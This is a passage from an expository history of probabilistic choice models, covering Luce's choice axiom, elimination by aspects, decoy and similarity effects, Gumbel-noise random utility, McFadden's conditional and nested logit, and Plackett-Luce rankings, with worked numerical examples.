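Tversky and Russo asked people which of two geometric figures had the larger area, a question with a correct answer. People judged the same difference in area more reliably when the figures had similar shapes, even though shape was irrelevant to the question. A single number for each figure's apparent size cannot describe this result, because the reliability of the judgment also depends on how similar the two shapes are.

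In 1971 Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno asked 234 students to choose between celebrities, saying with which of the two they would rather have an hour's conversation. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, which made 36 pairs. Rieskamp and colleagues report how often the choices in this and two earlier experiments broke strong stochastic transitivity:

| Experiment | Options | Sets of three that broke the condition |
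|---|---|---|
| Coombs and Pruitt, 1961 | Gambles with equal average winnings but different risks | 25% |
| Griswold and Luce, 1962 | Gambles for cigarettes | 26% |
| Rumelhart and Greeno, 1971 | Celebrities | 46% |

These percentages need a benchmark, because observed proportions vary by chance. If people like three options equally, every true probability is 0.5 and strong stochastic transitivity holds. But if the three observed proportions vary independently, they will form a circle a quarter of the time, which violates the condition. In the other three-quarters, the condition holds only if the proportion for the best against the worst is the largest, which happens in a third of those cases. The observed proportions will therefore violate the condition 75% of the time. The 46% for celebrities could include many near-ties. Rumelhart and Greeno also pooled the choices of many students, and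 if some students prefer athletes and others prefer film stars, pooling can produce the same pattern as it did for the commuters in the town with two buses.

The direction of the violations is stronger evidence than their number. A later experiment by Barbara Mellers and colleagues (1992) shows the pattern clearly. They used three gambles with about the same average winnings:

- A is a 29% chance of $3.00.
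- B is a 5% chance of $17.50.
- C is a 9% chance of $9.70.

People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that they prefer A to C at least 72% of the time, and the product rule predicts 79%, but they did so only 51% of the time. B and C offer similar chances of winning, so people seem to have compared them mainly on the prize, which is much larger for B. A and B offer very different chances, and B's larger prize counts for less in that comparison. Rieskamp and his co-authors calculated these proportions from the participants' ratings of how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other. The same pattern appeared when people played for real money.

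Similarity is not the only cause. In 1985 Jerome Busemeyer gave people choices between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid zero on average, but the winnings varied by about 5 cents in one and about 50 cents in the other.

| Sure amount | Chose the low-risk gamble over it | Chose the high-risk gamble over it |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 cent | 75% | 56% |
| Gain 1 cent | 30% | 50% |

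People choose the low-risk gamble over a small loss more often than they choose the high-risk one, but they choose it over a small gain less often. If each gamble had a single value, this order could not reverse. It probably reverses because people can easily see that a gamble varying by a few cents is better than losing a cent and worse than gaining one, while a swing of 50 cents makes the difference harder to see. Thurstone's general law can describe the reversal because it gives each object its own dispersion, but Case V and the Luce rule cannot.

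Rieskamp and his co-authors conclude that models that give each option a single number should be adequate when all the options are equally similar and equally easy to tell apart, but that consumers rarely face such sets of options. These conditions may explain why the rule did well with Clarke's speech sounds, although nobody had shown that those sounds were equally similar.

### Elimination by aspects

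Tversky proposed an alternative in 1972 that takes similarity into account. In *elimination by aspects*, an option is a collection of features, or aspects, such as "costs under $10" or "has a speedometer". Each aspect has a positive weight. As Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, explain, the theory describes a random process that eliminates options in stages, and does not assume that a consumer maximizes utility. The process has four steps:

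1. Ignore every aspect that all the options on the menu share, since it cannot separate them.
2. Pick one of the remaining aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Eliminate every option that lacks this aspect.
4. If more than one option is left, start again with the smaller menu.

Written as a formula, the probability of choosing x from menu T is

P(x, T) = Σ u(α) P(x, T(α)) / Σ u(β)

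Here u(α) is the weight of aspect α, and T(α) is the set of options in T that have it. The numerator sums over the aspects of x, and the denominator sums over the aspects that at least one option in T has. Both sums exclude aspects that every option in T has.

In the traveller's case, the car's aspects might have a total weight of 10. The two buses share aspects, such as not having to park, with a total weight of 9, and each has a colour with a weight of 1. The choice between the car and the blue bus is then even, at 10 against 9 + 1. The choice between the two buses is also even, because the shared aspects drop out and the colours have equal weight.

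With all three available, the weights add up to 10 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 21. The traveller picks one of the car's aspects with probability 10/21 and drives. With probability 9/21, the traveller picks an aspect that the buses share, which eliminates the car and leaves an even choice between the buses. The traveller picks each bus's colour with probability 1/21 and takes that bus. The car's probability is therefore 0.476, and each bus's is 1/21 + 9/21 × 1/2, or 0.262.

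In the next table, each bus's total weight stays at 10, but the amount the two buses share varies. A choice between any two options remains 50–50.

| Shared weight | Weight of each colour | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.476 | 0.262 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.251 |

In the first row the buses share no aspects, and the result is exactly the Luce rule. The same is true whenever no aspect belongs to more than one option. The first aspect a person picks then leaves only one option, so the probability of choosing an option is the total weight of its aspects divided by the total weight of all the aspects. An option's value in Luce's sense is the total weight of its aspects. Kohli and Jedidi likewise treat the multinomial logit model, the economists' version of the Luce rule, as a special case of elimination by aspects.

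The theory also handles Savage's example. Suppose the pony's aspects weigh 10, the aspects the two bicycles share weigh 10, and the speedometer weighs 0.5. The plain bicycle has no aspect that the one with the speedometer lacks, so the boy never chooses the plain one over it. The bicycle with the speedometer outweighs the pony by 10.5 to 10, so he chooses it over the pony only 51% of the time.

Tversky tested the similarity hypothesis by having eight people choose repeatedly among the same dot patterns, profiles of college applicants and gambles. This gave him the individual data that the pooled experiments lacked. The constant-ratio property held fairly well for the dots, but choices among applicants and among gambles departed from it in the direction he predicted. However, Davis-Stober and colleagues point out that the hypothesis makes two predictions for each set of options, one for each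 of the two similar options, and that much of Tversky's evidence supports only one of them.

Elimination by aspects fits better but needs many more weights. Three options can have six kinds of aspect that matter, three belonging to only one option and three shared by two. Only the ratios between weights count, so there are five free parameters. The choice probabilities for three options are also five independent numbers, so fitting them is a weak test of the theory. A researcher can make firmer predictions by deciding in advance which options share aspects, but the results then depend partly on that decision.

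The theory satisfies regularity, so some results remain impossible whatever the weights. It also cannot produce the *compromise effect*, in which adding a third option makes one of the original two the middle choice and increases its popularity relative to the other. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson demonstrated the effect in 1989 with three cameras that ranged from low price and quality to high. People were roughly indifferent between the cameras in pairs, but when they saw all three, they chose the middle one more often than either extreme.

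### How many choices a test needs

A direct test of the axiom compares the odds between two options on two menus, and odds are hard to estimate. If a person makes n choices from a menu, the variance of the estimated log-odds between x and y is approximately

(1/n) × [1/P(x) + 1/P(y)]

Under the axiom, the woman in the office kitchen, whose probabilities for coffee, tea and juice are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, should take coffee 75% of the time when the juice runs out. Suppose the true figure is 70%. An experimenter would need about 1,400 choices from each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one drink per working day, collecting those choices would take more than ten years.

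The experimenter needs even more observations when one option is rarely chosen. If she takes juice only 2% of the time, 1/P(juice) is 50 instead of 5, and it takes several times as many choices to estimate the odds of coffee over juice as precisely. *Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015) notes that Luce made a similar calculation in 1959 and concluded that a reliable test would require several thousand observations. He suggested getting them from psychophysical experiments, where people can make many quick judgments about tones or weights.

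It is hard to test preferences with this many choices. A person who chooses among the same three holidays 3,000 times will soon repeat her earlier answers, and pooling the choices of 3,000 people mixes different tastes, which can look like a violation of the Luce rule. Ahn and colleagues suggest testing averages instead, for options that consist of measurable quantities, such as baskets of wine, cheese and meat. If the options on a menu fall into two clearly separate groups, the Luce rule implies that the average basket chosen from the whole menu lies on a straight line between the averages chosen from each group. An average is easier to estimate than a ratio of two probabilities, so this test can work with smaller samples.

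A small experiment can miss a violation of the rule, so early successes such as Clarke's show only that the rule is a good approximation in some tasks. Large violations, like those for the gambles A, B and C, are easier to detect.

### Luce's verdict

Luce reviewed the evidence in *The choice axiom after twenty years* (1977). He accepted that many experiments had shown that the axiom holds only under delicate conditions. But he thought economists and sociologists would have reason to accept assumptions that were at best approximately true, because they needed simple and rational foundations for complex theories. In sociology, Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo had already tested the axiom on people's comparisons and rankings of occupations in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige* (1974), hoping to measure prestige on a ratio scale.

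He was less hopeful about psychophysics, the field that could supply enough data. He had tried to apply choice models there and concluded that the approach was not very promising. He had not worked on the axiom for more than 12 years.

The book's chapter on learning had used values to describe how experience changes behaviour. In its *beta model*, each outcome multiplies the value of a response by a constant. If two responses start with equal values and each reward doubles the value of one of them, the probability of that response rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5. Because the order of multiplication does not matter, the model implies that a success followed by a failure has the same effect as a failure followed by a success. This prediction is hard to test because averaging hides the course of learning, as Luce complained in 1997.

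In the chapter on gambles, Luce made a stranger prediction about two gambles that both pay prize a if some event happens and prize b if it does not, but that depend on different events. He assumed that a person picks the first gamble either when she prefers a to b at that moment and thinks the first event more likely, or when she prefers b and thinks the first event less likely. If she prefers a 80% of the time and thinks the first event more likely 75% of the time, she picks the first gamble with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

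Suppose there is a third event, which she thinks less likely than the second 75% of the time. If her judgments of likelihood obey the product rule, she thinks the first event more likely than the third 90% of the time. She should then pick the first gamble over the third with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. But she picks the first gamble over the second with probability 0.65, and the second over the third with the same probability. If her choices between gambles also obey the product rule, she should pick the first over the third with probability 0.78. The assumptions conflict whenever her judgments of likelihood change gradually in this way. Luce concluded that her probability of choosing a gamble should change in steps, rather than smoothly, as the event becomes more likely.

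In 1962, Luce and Elizabeth Shipley published an experiment in which they looked for these steps. Smooth curves were the more familiar finding. When Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee raised the prize of a gamble in 1951, the frequency with which people accepted it rose along an S-shaped curve, although they varied the prize and not the event.

### The attraction effect

Luce wrote in his 1977 survey that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet contradicted. Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley had already described a hypothetical exception in 1974, in which a woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and does not want one that somebody else could also buy. If the shop puts out a duplicate of the first hat, she becomes more likely to buy the second. That exception depends on her wish to be unique, but in 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto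 found violations in choices among ordinary products.

They gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. One beer, the *target*, cost 80 cents less for a six-pack than its *competitor*, but its quality rating was 20 points lower. They then added a *decoy* that was worse than the target on at least one attribute and better on neither, but was not worse than the competitor on both. For example, a decoy could cost the same as the target but be rated 10 points lower in quality. Nobody has a reason to buy this decoy when the target is available, but it is still cheaper than the competitor.

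The students chose decoys only 2% of the time, but the decoys changed how they chose among the other options. In a comparison between groups, 44% chose one of the cars when there was no decoy, and 66% chose it when a decoy made it look better. This is called the *attraction effect*. It violates regularity because adding an option raised another option's share.

The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks after the first session, 93 students made the choices again without the decoys. Apart from the few cases where a student had chosen the decoy, 109 choices changed, and in 63% of these the student had chosen the target when the decoy was present. The target's overall share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues suggested that students had remembered and repeated their first answers, which would hide some of the effect.

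The result contradicts part (ii) of Luce's axiom, which implies that deleting a decoy nobody chooses over the target should leave the other choice probabilities unchanged. It also reverses the similarity effect, since the decoy usually resembles the target more than it resembles the competitor and should take more choices from the target. Elimination by aspects cannot explain the result either. The researchers offered several possible reasons, including that a very low-quality decoy may make the quality gap between the other two options seem smaller, or that people may compare options in pairs and discard the competitor after seeing it beside the decoy. Trueblood (2013) notes in *Not Just for Consumers* that the similarity, compromise and attraction effects all violate simple scalability.

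Researchers later found the attraction effect in choices among gambles, job applicants and political candidates, but it depends on how the options are presented. Davis-Stober and his co-authors describe experiments in which one or another of the three effects vanished or reversed. The effects appear more reliably when the attributes are concrete and easy to compare, such as prices, and when people have time to think. Menus without a deliberate decoy seem to produce few clear violations of regularity. In one experiment, the choices of only 4 of 141 participants gave strong evidence against a stricter condition that implies regularity.

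## The same rule from noisy utilities, and its extension to rankings, 1957 to 1977

Thurstone's theory is what economists call a *random utility model*. Each option has a fixed utility, random noise raises or lowers it on every occasion, and the person chooses the option with the highest noisy utility. In his 1959 book, Luce left open which kind of noise, if any, would make these choices follow his rule.

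### Near agreement on menus of two

Luce already knew that Case V and the choice axiom make almost the same predictions for pairs. Yellott recounts that the book included a table showing this. Suppose a person chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. The product rule then gives A over C a probability of 84.5%, and Case V gives 85.3%. Even an experimenter who knew the first two probabilities exactly would need about 16,000 choices between A and C to have an 80% chance of telling the two predictions apart.

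A third model, which the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed for animals in 1969, gives similar figures. In his model, each option has a threshold, and a fluctuating level of excitation has to exceed it before the animal will choose that option. If the excitation exceeds both thresholds, the animal picks either option with equal probability. If it exceeds neither, the animal waits for another fluctuation. The table gives each model's prediction for A over C:

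| A over B, and B over C | Choice axiom | Case V | Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.680 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.920 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.980 |

Dawkins published a large amount of data on pairs, and Yellott notes that all three models fit it very well.

In a random utility model, the choice between two options depends only on the difference between their noisy utilities. In 1957 Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick proved that a model with independent noise agrees with the choice axiom on every pair if and only if the difference between two options' noise follows a logistic distribution. In this distribution, the probability of a value below x is the logistic function of x. Luce therefore asked which noise on the separate options has logistic differences, and whether any such noise also gives his rule on larger menus.

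### A race between waiting times

Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found a form of noise that produces Luce's rule on every menu, and Luce and Suppes reported their result in 1965. The proof treats the choice as a race between the options. In the example of the colleague who values coffee, tea and juice at 5, 3 and 2, each drink comes to her office on its own trolley, and she takes the one that arrives first. The trolleys arrive independently and at random, at rates of 5, 3 and 2 per hour, so the average waits are 12, 20 and 30 minutes.

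1. If a trolley arrives at a constant rate v, the probability that it has still not come after time t is e^(−vt). Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time.

2. For coffee to win the race at time t, the coffee trolley must arrive at that moment, and neither of the others may have arrived before. The probability density of this is 5e^(−5t) × e^(−3t) × e^(−2t), or 5e^(−10t). Adding this up over all possible times gives 5/10. For any menu S with total value V, the same calculation gives

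   P(x, S) = ∫ v(x) e^(−Vt) dt = v(x) / V

   which is the Luce rule.

3. We can write each waiting time as T(x) = Y(x) / v(x), where Y(x) is an exponential waiting time with a rate of 1. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

   −log T(x) = log v(x) − log Y(x)

The first term on the right is the utility u(x), and the second is noise. The shortest waiting time has the largest −log T, so the first trolley to arrive is also the option with the highest noisy utility.

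4. The noise −log Y is at most z when Y is at least e^(−z), which has probability exp(−e^(−z)). This is the *Gumbel distribution*, which Yellott calls the double exponential.

Independent Gumbel noise added to fixed utilities therefore gives exactly the Luce rule, with each option's value equal to e^u. The race also helps explain the constant-ratio property. The coffee trolley is 5/3 times as likely as the tea trolley to arrive next, however long she has waited, and cancelling the juice trolley does not change that. The race is only a device for the proof, so the result can hold even if real decision times are not exponentially distributed.

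The Gumbel distribution peaks at 0 but is lopsided. The noise exceeds 2 about 13% of the time and falls below −2 only about once in 1,600 times. The distribution became prominent in statistics in 1928, when R. A. Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett showed that it is one of three forms that the distribution of the largest of many random numbers can approach. Thurstone had chosen the normal curve a year earlier, mainly because it was familiar and fitted well. Yellott remarks that if Thurstone had chosen the Gumbel instead, he would in effect have discovered the choice axiom.

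### Yellott's theorems

Luce and Suppes conjectured, without proof, that no other reasonably well-behaved noise would work. Yellott settled the question in 1977 for models in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option.

The conjecture is false for menus of two, because the differences are still logistic if the Gumbel distribution is reversed so that its long tail points downwards. There are also stranger solutions, including one that R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott thought nobody would ever be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. Thurstone's Case V does not have this problem, because a theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the difference between two independent variables is normal, each of them must be normal too. Thurstone had assumed this in 1927, before it was proved.

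A menu of three is enough to distinguish the Gumbel distribution from its mirror image. If coffee has a value of 5, tea 3 and juice 2, both distributions give the same choice probabilities for every pair of drinks. On the full menu, Gumbel noise gives probabilities of 0.500, 0.300 and 0.200, while the reversed noise gives 0.533, 0.298 and 0.170. Yellott proved more generally that if a model with independent noise satisfies the choice axiom on all menus of two and three, its noise must follow a Gumbel distribution, apart from a change of unit or a constant shift.

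The proof relies on characteristic functions, which encode a whole probability distribution in a single function. If two noise distributions give the same choices on every menu of three, then, once we have matched their units, their characteristic functions f and g must satisfy

g(s) g(t) g(−s − t) = f(s) f(t) f(−s − t)

for all s and t. The characteristic function of the Gumbel distribution is never zero, so we can divide one side by the other. The ratio h = g/f then satisfies h(s) h(t) = h(s + t). The only solutions that can come from probability distributions have the form e^(ibt), which corresponds to adding the constant b to the noise. Adding the same constant to every option changes no choices.

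Yellott also looked for a simple principle that might have led Thurstone to the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a person can take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the table instead held ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk, and she could still take only one drink, it seems reasonable that her probability of taking coffee should stay the same. Yellott called this *invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set*. The choice axiom implies it, because multiplying the total value of each kind of drink by ten leaves the proportions unchanged, but the invariance alone does not imply the axiom.

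In a model with independent noise, it does. Each cup gets its own noise, so the best of the ten coffees has coffee's utility plus the largest of ten draws. If F(x) is the probability that one draw is at most x, the probability that the largest of k draws is at most x is F(x)^k. For the choices never to change, taking the largest of k draws must do no more than shift the noise by a constant. The Gumbel distribution has this property:

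[exp(−e^(−x))]^k = exp(−k e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − log k)))

With ten of each drink, every type gains log 10, or 2.30, so the differences between types stay the same. Yellott proved that no other distribution behaves this way for every k. With normal noise, the largest of ten draws varies less than a single draw, so people choose the better drink more often when there are ten of each. If coffee's utility is one standard deviation above tea's, a person chooses coffee 76% of the time from one cup of each, but about 89% of the time from ten cups of each.

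This derivation depends on giving identical cups separate noise. If all ten cups of coffee shared the same noise, ten would be no better than one, and any distribution would satisfy the principle. But when only one type is duplicated, separate noise produces the result Debreu found absurd. With two cups of coffee and one of tea, only coffee gains log 2, so its odds over tea double.

Uniqueness also fails if the noise is not independent across options. For example, a good mood might raise all the utilities by the same random amount. This makes the noise correlated but changes no choices, whatever distribution the amount follows. In 1979 David Strauss described another exception, a family of correlated Gumbel variables. *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023) shows that this family still gives the Luce rule. Yellott concluded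 that there is no hope of identifying the noise distribution from choices if the noise may be correlated.

### McFadden's conditional logit

Luce's theory gives each option a value of its own, which we can learn only from choices that include the option. It cannot predict how many people will use a railway that has not opened yet. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 1974, made the utilities depend on measured attributes instead. For commuting, the utility of each way to travel might be

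u = −0.05 × minutes − 0.20 × dollars

The weights are the same for every option, and a researcher estimates them by maximum likelihood from a record of people's trips. With these invented weights, a 20-minute drive that costs $6 has a utility of −2.2, and a 40-minute bus ride that costs $2 has a utility of −2.4. The Luce rule then gives the car 55% of trips. If a new train takes 30 minutes and costs $4, its utility is −2.3. Before anyone has taken the train, the model predicts 37% of trips by car, 33% by train and 30% by bus. The ratio of the weights implies that these commuters would pay 25 cents to save a minute.

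McFadden's travellers each choose what is best for them, and the noise instead stands for attributes that the researcher did not measure and for differences in taste. The probabilities therefore describe a population and need not describe variation in any one person's choices.

McFadden tested the approach on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. He recalled in Access Magazine that the official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of all work trips. His team surveyed travellers before the railway was running and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that they had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. Errors in different parts of the forecast may have cancelled out, so its accuracy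 is weak evidence for the Luce rule itself.

The constant-ratio property made some of this work much easier. A family buying a house may have thousands to choose from, too many for a researcher to describe. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden showed that a researcher can compare the chosen house with a small random sample of the others and still estimate the weights correctly, given enough data. This works because, under the Luce rule, the odds among the houses compared do not depend on the houses left out. If the sampling favours some kinds of house, the researcher can correct for this by adjusting the utilities.

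### Noise that similar options share

Two similar houses in the same town probably share attributes that the researcher did not measure, such as a good local school. If so, their noise is correlated, and the Luce rule no longer follows. Correlated noise suggests a way to account for the similarity effect within random utility models. When two options share most of their noise, they tend to be good or bad together, so adding the second barely raises the chance that one of them beats the rest.

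One approach is to return to the normal distribution. Thurstone's general law already allowed correlated responses, and Hausman and Wise (1978) proposed a practical method for estimating a model of this kind in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*. They considered the constant-ratio property quite unrealistic in many situations. But models with normal noise have no simple formula for choice probabilities on menus of three or more options.

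McFadden kept the Gumbel distribution and found a family of models that do have simple formulas. In the *nested logit* model, the researcher sorts the options into groups, and a number σ between 0 and 1 measures how similar the unmeasured attributes are within a group. If option 1 is on its own and options 2 and 3 form a group, the probability of choosing option 1 is

P(1) = v₁ / (v₁ + [v₂^(1/(1−σ)) + v₃^(1/(1−σ))]^(1−σ))

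Take Debreu's music lover, with a value of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each of the two Beethoven recordings. The bracket becomes 2 × 2^(1−σ), so the pair of Beethovens counts as 4 when σ is 0 and shrinks towards 2 as σ approaches 1:

| σ | Debussy | Each Beethoven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.243 |
| 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.217 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 |

The first row shows the Luce rule's prediction, and the last shows the result Debreu thought plausible. In every row, the listener chooses the Debussy over a single Beethoven 60% of the time.

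The same model can account for Savage's example of the pony and bicycles. Between two options in the same group, the odds are the ratio of their values raised to the power 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.9, a boy who values the bicycle with the speedometer 1.58 times as highly as the plain one will choose it over the plain one 99% of the time. If he is undecided between the pony and the plain bicycle, he will choose the one with the speedometer over the pony 61% of the time rather than 99%.

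Debreu had asked for a rule, set in advance, for deciding which options belong together. Nested logit only partly meets this demand, because the researcher can estimate σ from the data but must still choose the groups. An estimate near 0 means the grouping is unnecessary. McFadden showed that any σ from 0 up to 1 is consistent with people maximizing a noisy utility.

Correlated noise cannot explain the attraction effect. If the existing options keep the same noisy utilities when a new one is added, the new option may beat the best of them, but it cannot change which of them is best. Every random utility model of this kind therefore satisfies regularity, whatever its noise, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one.

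### Rankings as repeated choices

Luce also extended his rule from single choices to rankings. Suppose a person ranks options by choosing the best one, then the best of those that remain, and so on, and follows the Luce rule with the same values at every step. The probability of the ranking x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is then

P = v(x₁)/[v(x₁) + … + v(xₙ)] × v(x₂)/[v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ)] × …

This is the *Plackett-Luce model*, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, who published it in 1975. For the colleague with values of 5, 3 and 2, the probability that she ranks coffee first is 5/10. Tea and juice remain, and she puts tea next with probability 3/5, so the ranking of coffee, tea, juice has a probability of 0.3. The others follow in the same way:

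| Ranking, best to worst | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 5/10 × 3/5 | 0.300 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 5/10 × 2/5 | 0.200 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 3/10 × 5/7 | 0.214 |
| Tea, juice, coffee | 3/10 × 2/7 | 0.086 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 2/10 × 5/8 | 0.125 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 2/10 × 3/8 | 0.075 |

The race gives the same probabilities if she ranks the drinks in the order the trolleys arrive. Once the coffee trolley has come, the other two are as likely to arrive in the next minute as they were at the start, so the race for second place is a new race between tea and juice. So ranking options by their noisy utilities, with independent Gumbel noise, also produces the Plackett-Luce model, even if she doesn't make the choices one after another.

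The ranking probabilities also match her choice probabilities for pairs. Coffee is above tea in the first, second and fifth rankings. Their probabilities add up to 0.625, which is also the probability that she chooses coffee when only coffee and tea are available.

Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020), in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, reverse the argument and derive the choice axiom from a condition on rankings. The condition, which they call *independence from the past*, requires the order of the lower-ranked options to be independent of which options came above them and in what order. In the table, tea is above juice in 60% of all rankings, and also in 60% of those that start with coffee. They prove that this condition implies the Plackett-Luce model. The choice axiom follows if the person also chooses from a smaller menu by taking the option that is highest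 in her current ranking.

### Ranking from the bottom up

A person could also build a ranking by picking the worst option first. For a menu of two, it makes no difference whether she names the better or the worse drink. If she picks coffee over tea as the better drink with odds of 5 to 3, she picks tea over coffee as the worse one with the same odds. The natural values for picking the worst are therefore the reciprocals of her values for picking the best: 1/5 for coffee, 1/3 for tea and 1/2 for juice.

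With three drinks, the two procedures no longer match. Using the reciprocals, she picks juice as the worst with probability (1/2) / (1/5 + 1/3 + 1/2), or 0.484. She then picks tea as the worse of the remaining two with probability 0.625, so the ranking of coffee, tea, juice has a probability of 0.302. The complete comparison is:

| Ranking, best to worst | Picking the best first | Picking the worst first |
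|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 0.214 | 0.181 |
| Tea, juice, coffee | 0.086 | 0.116 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 0.075 | 0.077 |

Coffee is last in 16.1% of the rankings in the first column and 19.4% of those in the second. Choosing different values could not remove this disagreement, because the pairs already determine the ratios between the values.

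Luce proved in 1959 that this conflict is unavoidable unless all the options are equally likely. De Palma and Kilani give a short proof for anyone whose best and worst choices come from the same ranking. For three options x, y and z, the probability that x is the worst is

1 − P(x beats y) − P(x beats z) + P(x beats both)

The last term corrects for double counting, since the two terms before it both include the rankings in which x beats both y and z. If we insert the Luce rule with values v for the best choice, and require the result to equal the Luce rule with values 1/v for the worst, the equation holds only if v(x)² = v(y) × v(z). The same must hold for y, so v(y)² = v(x) × v(z). Dividing one equation by the other shows that v(x) = v(y), and repeating the step with z shows that all three values are equal.

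Yellott explained the result by the shape of the noise. Picking the option with the lowest noisy utility is the same as reversing all the signs and picking the highest. Reversing the signs mirrors the Gumbel distribution, and he proved that the mirrored distribution does not give the Luce rule on menus of three. Normal noise is symmetric, so Case V has no such conflict.

He also described a way to avoid the conflict. If the person reverses only the utilities when she looks for the worst option, and the noise keeps its original shape, her best and worst choices both follow the Luce rule, and the values for worst choices are the reciprocals of those for best choices. However, the two kinds of choice then no longer come from a single noisy ranking. The conflict matters in practice because many surveys in health, marketing and transport ask people for both the best and the worst item on a list.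 According to de Palma and Kilani, most software for these surveys multiplies the Luce-rule probability of choosing the best item by the Luce-rule probability, with utilities reversed, of choosing the worst of the remaining items. They propose alternatives that assume one underlying ranking.

### A comparison of the two kinds of noise

Case V and the Luce rule are hard to tell apart when people choose between two options, but their predictions diverge as the number of options grows. In a memory test, a person has to find the one item she saw before among new ones. If she succeeds 84% of the time with two items, the Luce rule predicts about 43% success with eight, while a model with normal noise predicts about 53%.

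Michel Treisman and Andrew Faulkner used this kind of comparison in 1985 with sounds, but they had only six participants, who had to remember more sounds when there were more options. Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023), in *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?*, avoided this added memory load by showing all the options on a screen. In their first experiment, 30 students looked at four coloured circles for one second. After a short delay, a cue marked the position of one circle, and the students picked its colour from 2, 4, 8 or 16 colours. In the second, another 30 students saw five photographs of objects in quick succession, then picked the one object they had seen from 2, 4 or 8.

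The number of options appears only at the test, so it should not affect how well the students remember. A good model should therefore find the same strength of memory on every menu. In the model with normal noise, this strength is d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average response to the remembered item and the average response to a new one. In the Luce rule, which Robinson and colleagues call *softmax* when they write it with exponentials, the strength is β, and the probability of a correct answer from n unrelated objects is e^β / (e^β + n − 1). The average estimates were:

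| Options | d′, colours | β, colours | d′, objects | β, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.79 | 2.42 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 2.50 | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 2.85 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 3.07 | – | – |

The two models fitted about equally well when each student's strength could vary with menu size. When it had to stay the same, normal noise fitted better in both experiments. The average advantage was small, but too consistent across students to be likely by chance.

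Normal noise was not a perfect description either. In the object experiment, d′ rose by 13% between menus of two and eight, while β rose by 35%. Robinson and colleagues also report that β varied more across menus than d′ did, but β's values are also larger. Relative to its average, β typically varied by 20% in the object experiment and d′ by 16%. The gap was much wider in the colour experiment, where the figures were 20% and 11%.

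Robinson and colleagues take the result as a clue to how memory works. If the brain adds up or averages many small signals about an item, the total will be approximately normal. If it uses only the strongest signal, that signal will tend towards a Gumbel distribution. They conclude that people pool the signals, although noise can be normal for other reasons.

The object experiment also bears on the choice axiom, whose constant-ratio property requires the odds of choosing the remembered object over any one new object to be the same on menus of two and eight. For the average student, these odds nearly doubled, from about 5.5 to 1 (β = 1.71) to about 10 to 1 (β = 2.30).

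## Is the axiom a principle of rational choice? Later derivations, 1977 to 2026

People often violate the choice axiom, but it could still be a rule they ought to follow, just as mistakes in arithmetic do not show that its rules are wrong. In his 1977 survey, Luce wrote that perhaps the axiom's greatest strength was "as a canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to his writings of 1957 and 1959. On this view, a person who cannot choose perfectly but does the best she can should follow the Luce rule. The rule may instead be a convenient regularity that a reasonable person is free to break.

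### Consistent choices and consistent tie-breaking

Economists usually test the consistency of choices with the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose a woman would accept either coffee or tea from {coffee, tea, juice}, but not juice. The weak axiom requires her to accept both coffee and tea when the juice runs out, and only coffee when the tea runs out. In general, if a smaller menu still contains some of the options she would accept from a larger one, she must accept exactly those. Someone who passes this test on every menu behaves as if she ranks all the options, with ties allowed, and accepts the best ones on the menu.

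Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors treat an option as acceptable if the person chooses it with positive probability. They use Luce's 1957 version of the axiom, which applies part (i) to every menu, including those with certain choices. They prove that a person satisfies it exactly when two conditions hold:

- The options she sometimes chooses from each menu satisfy the weak axiom.
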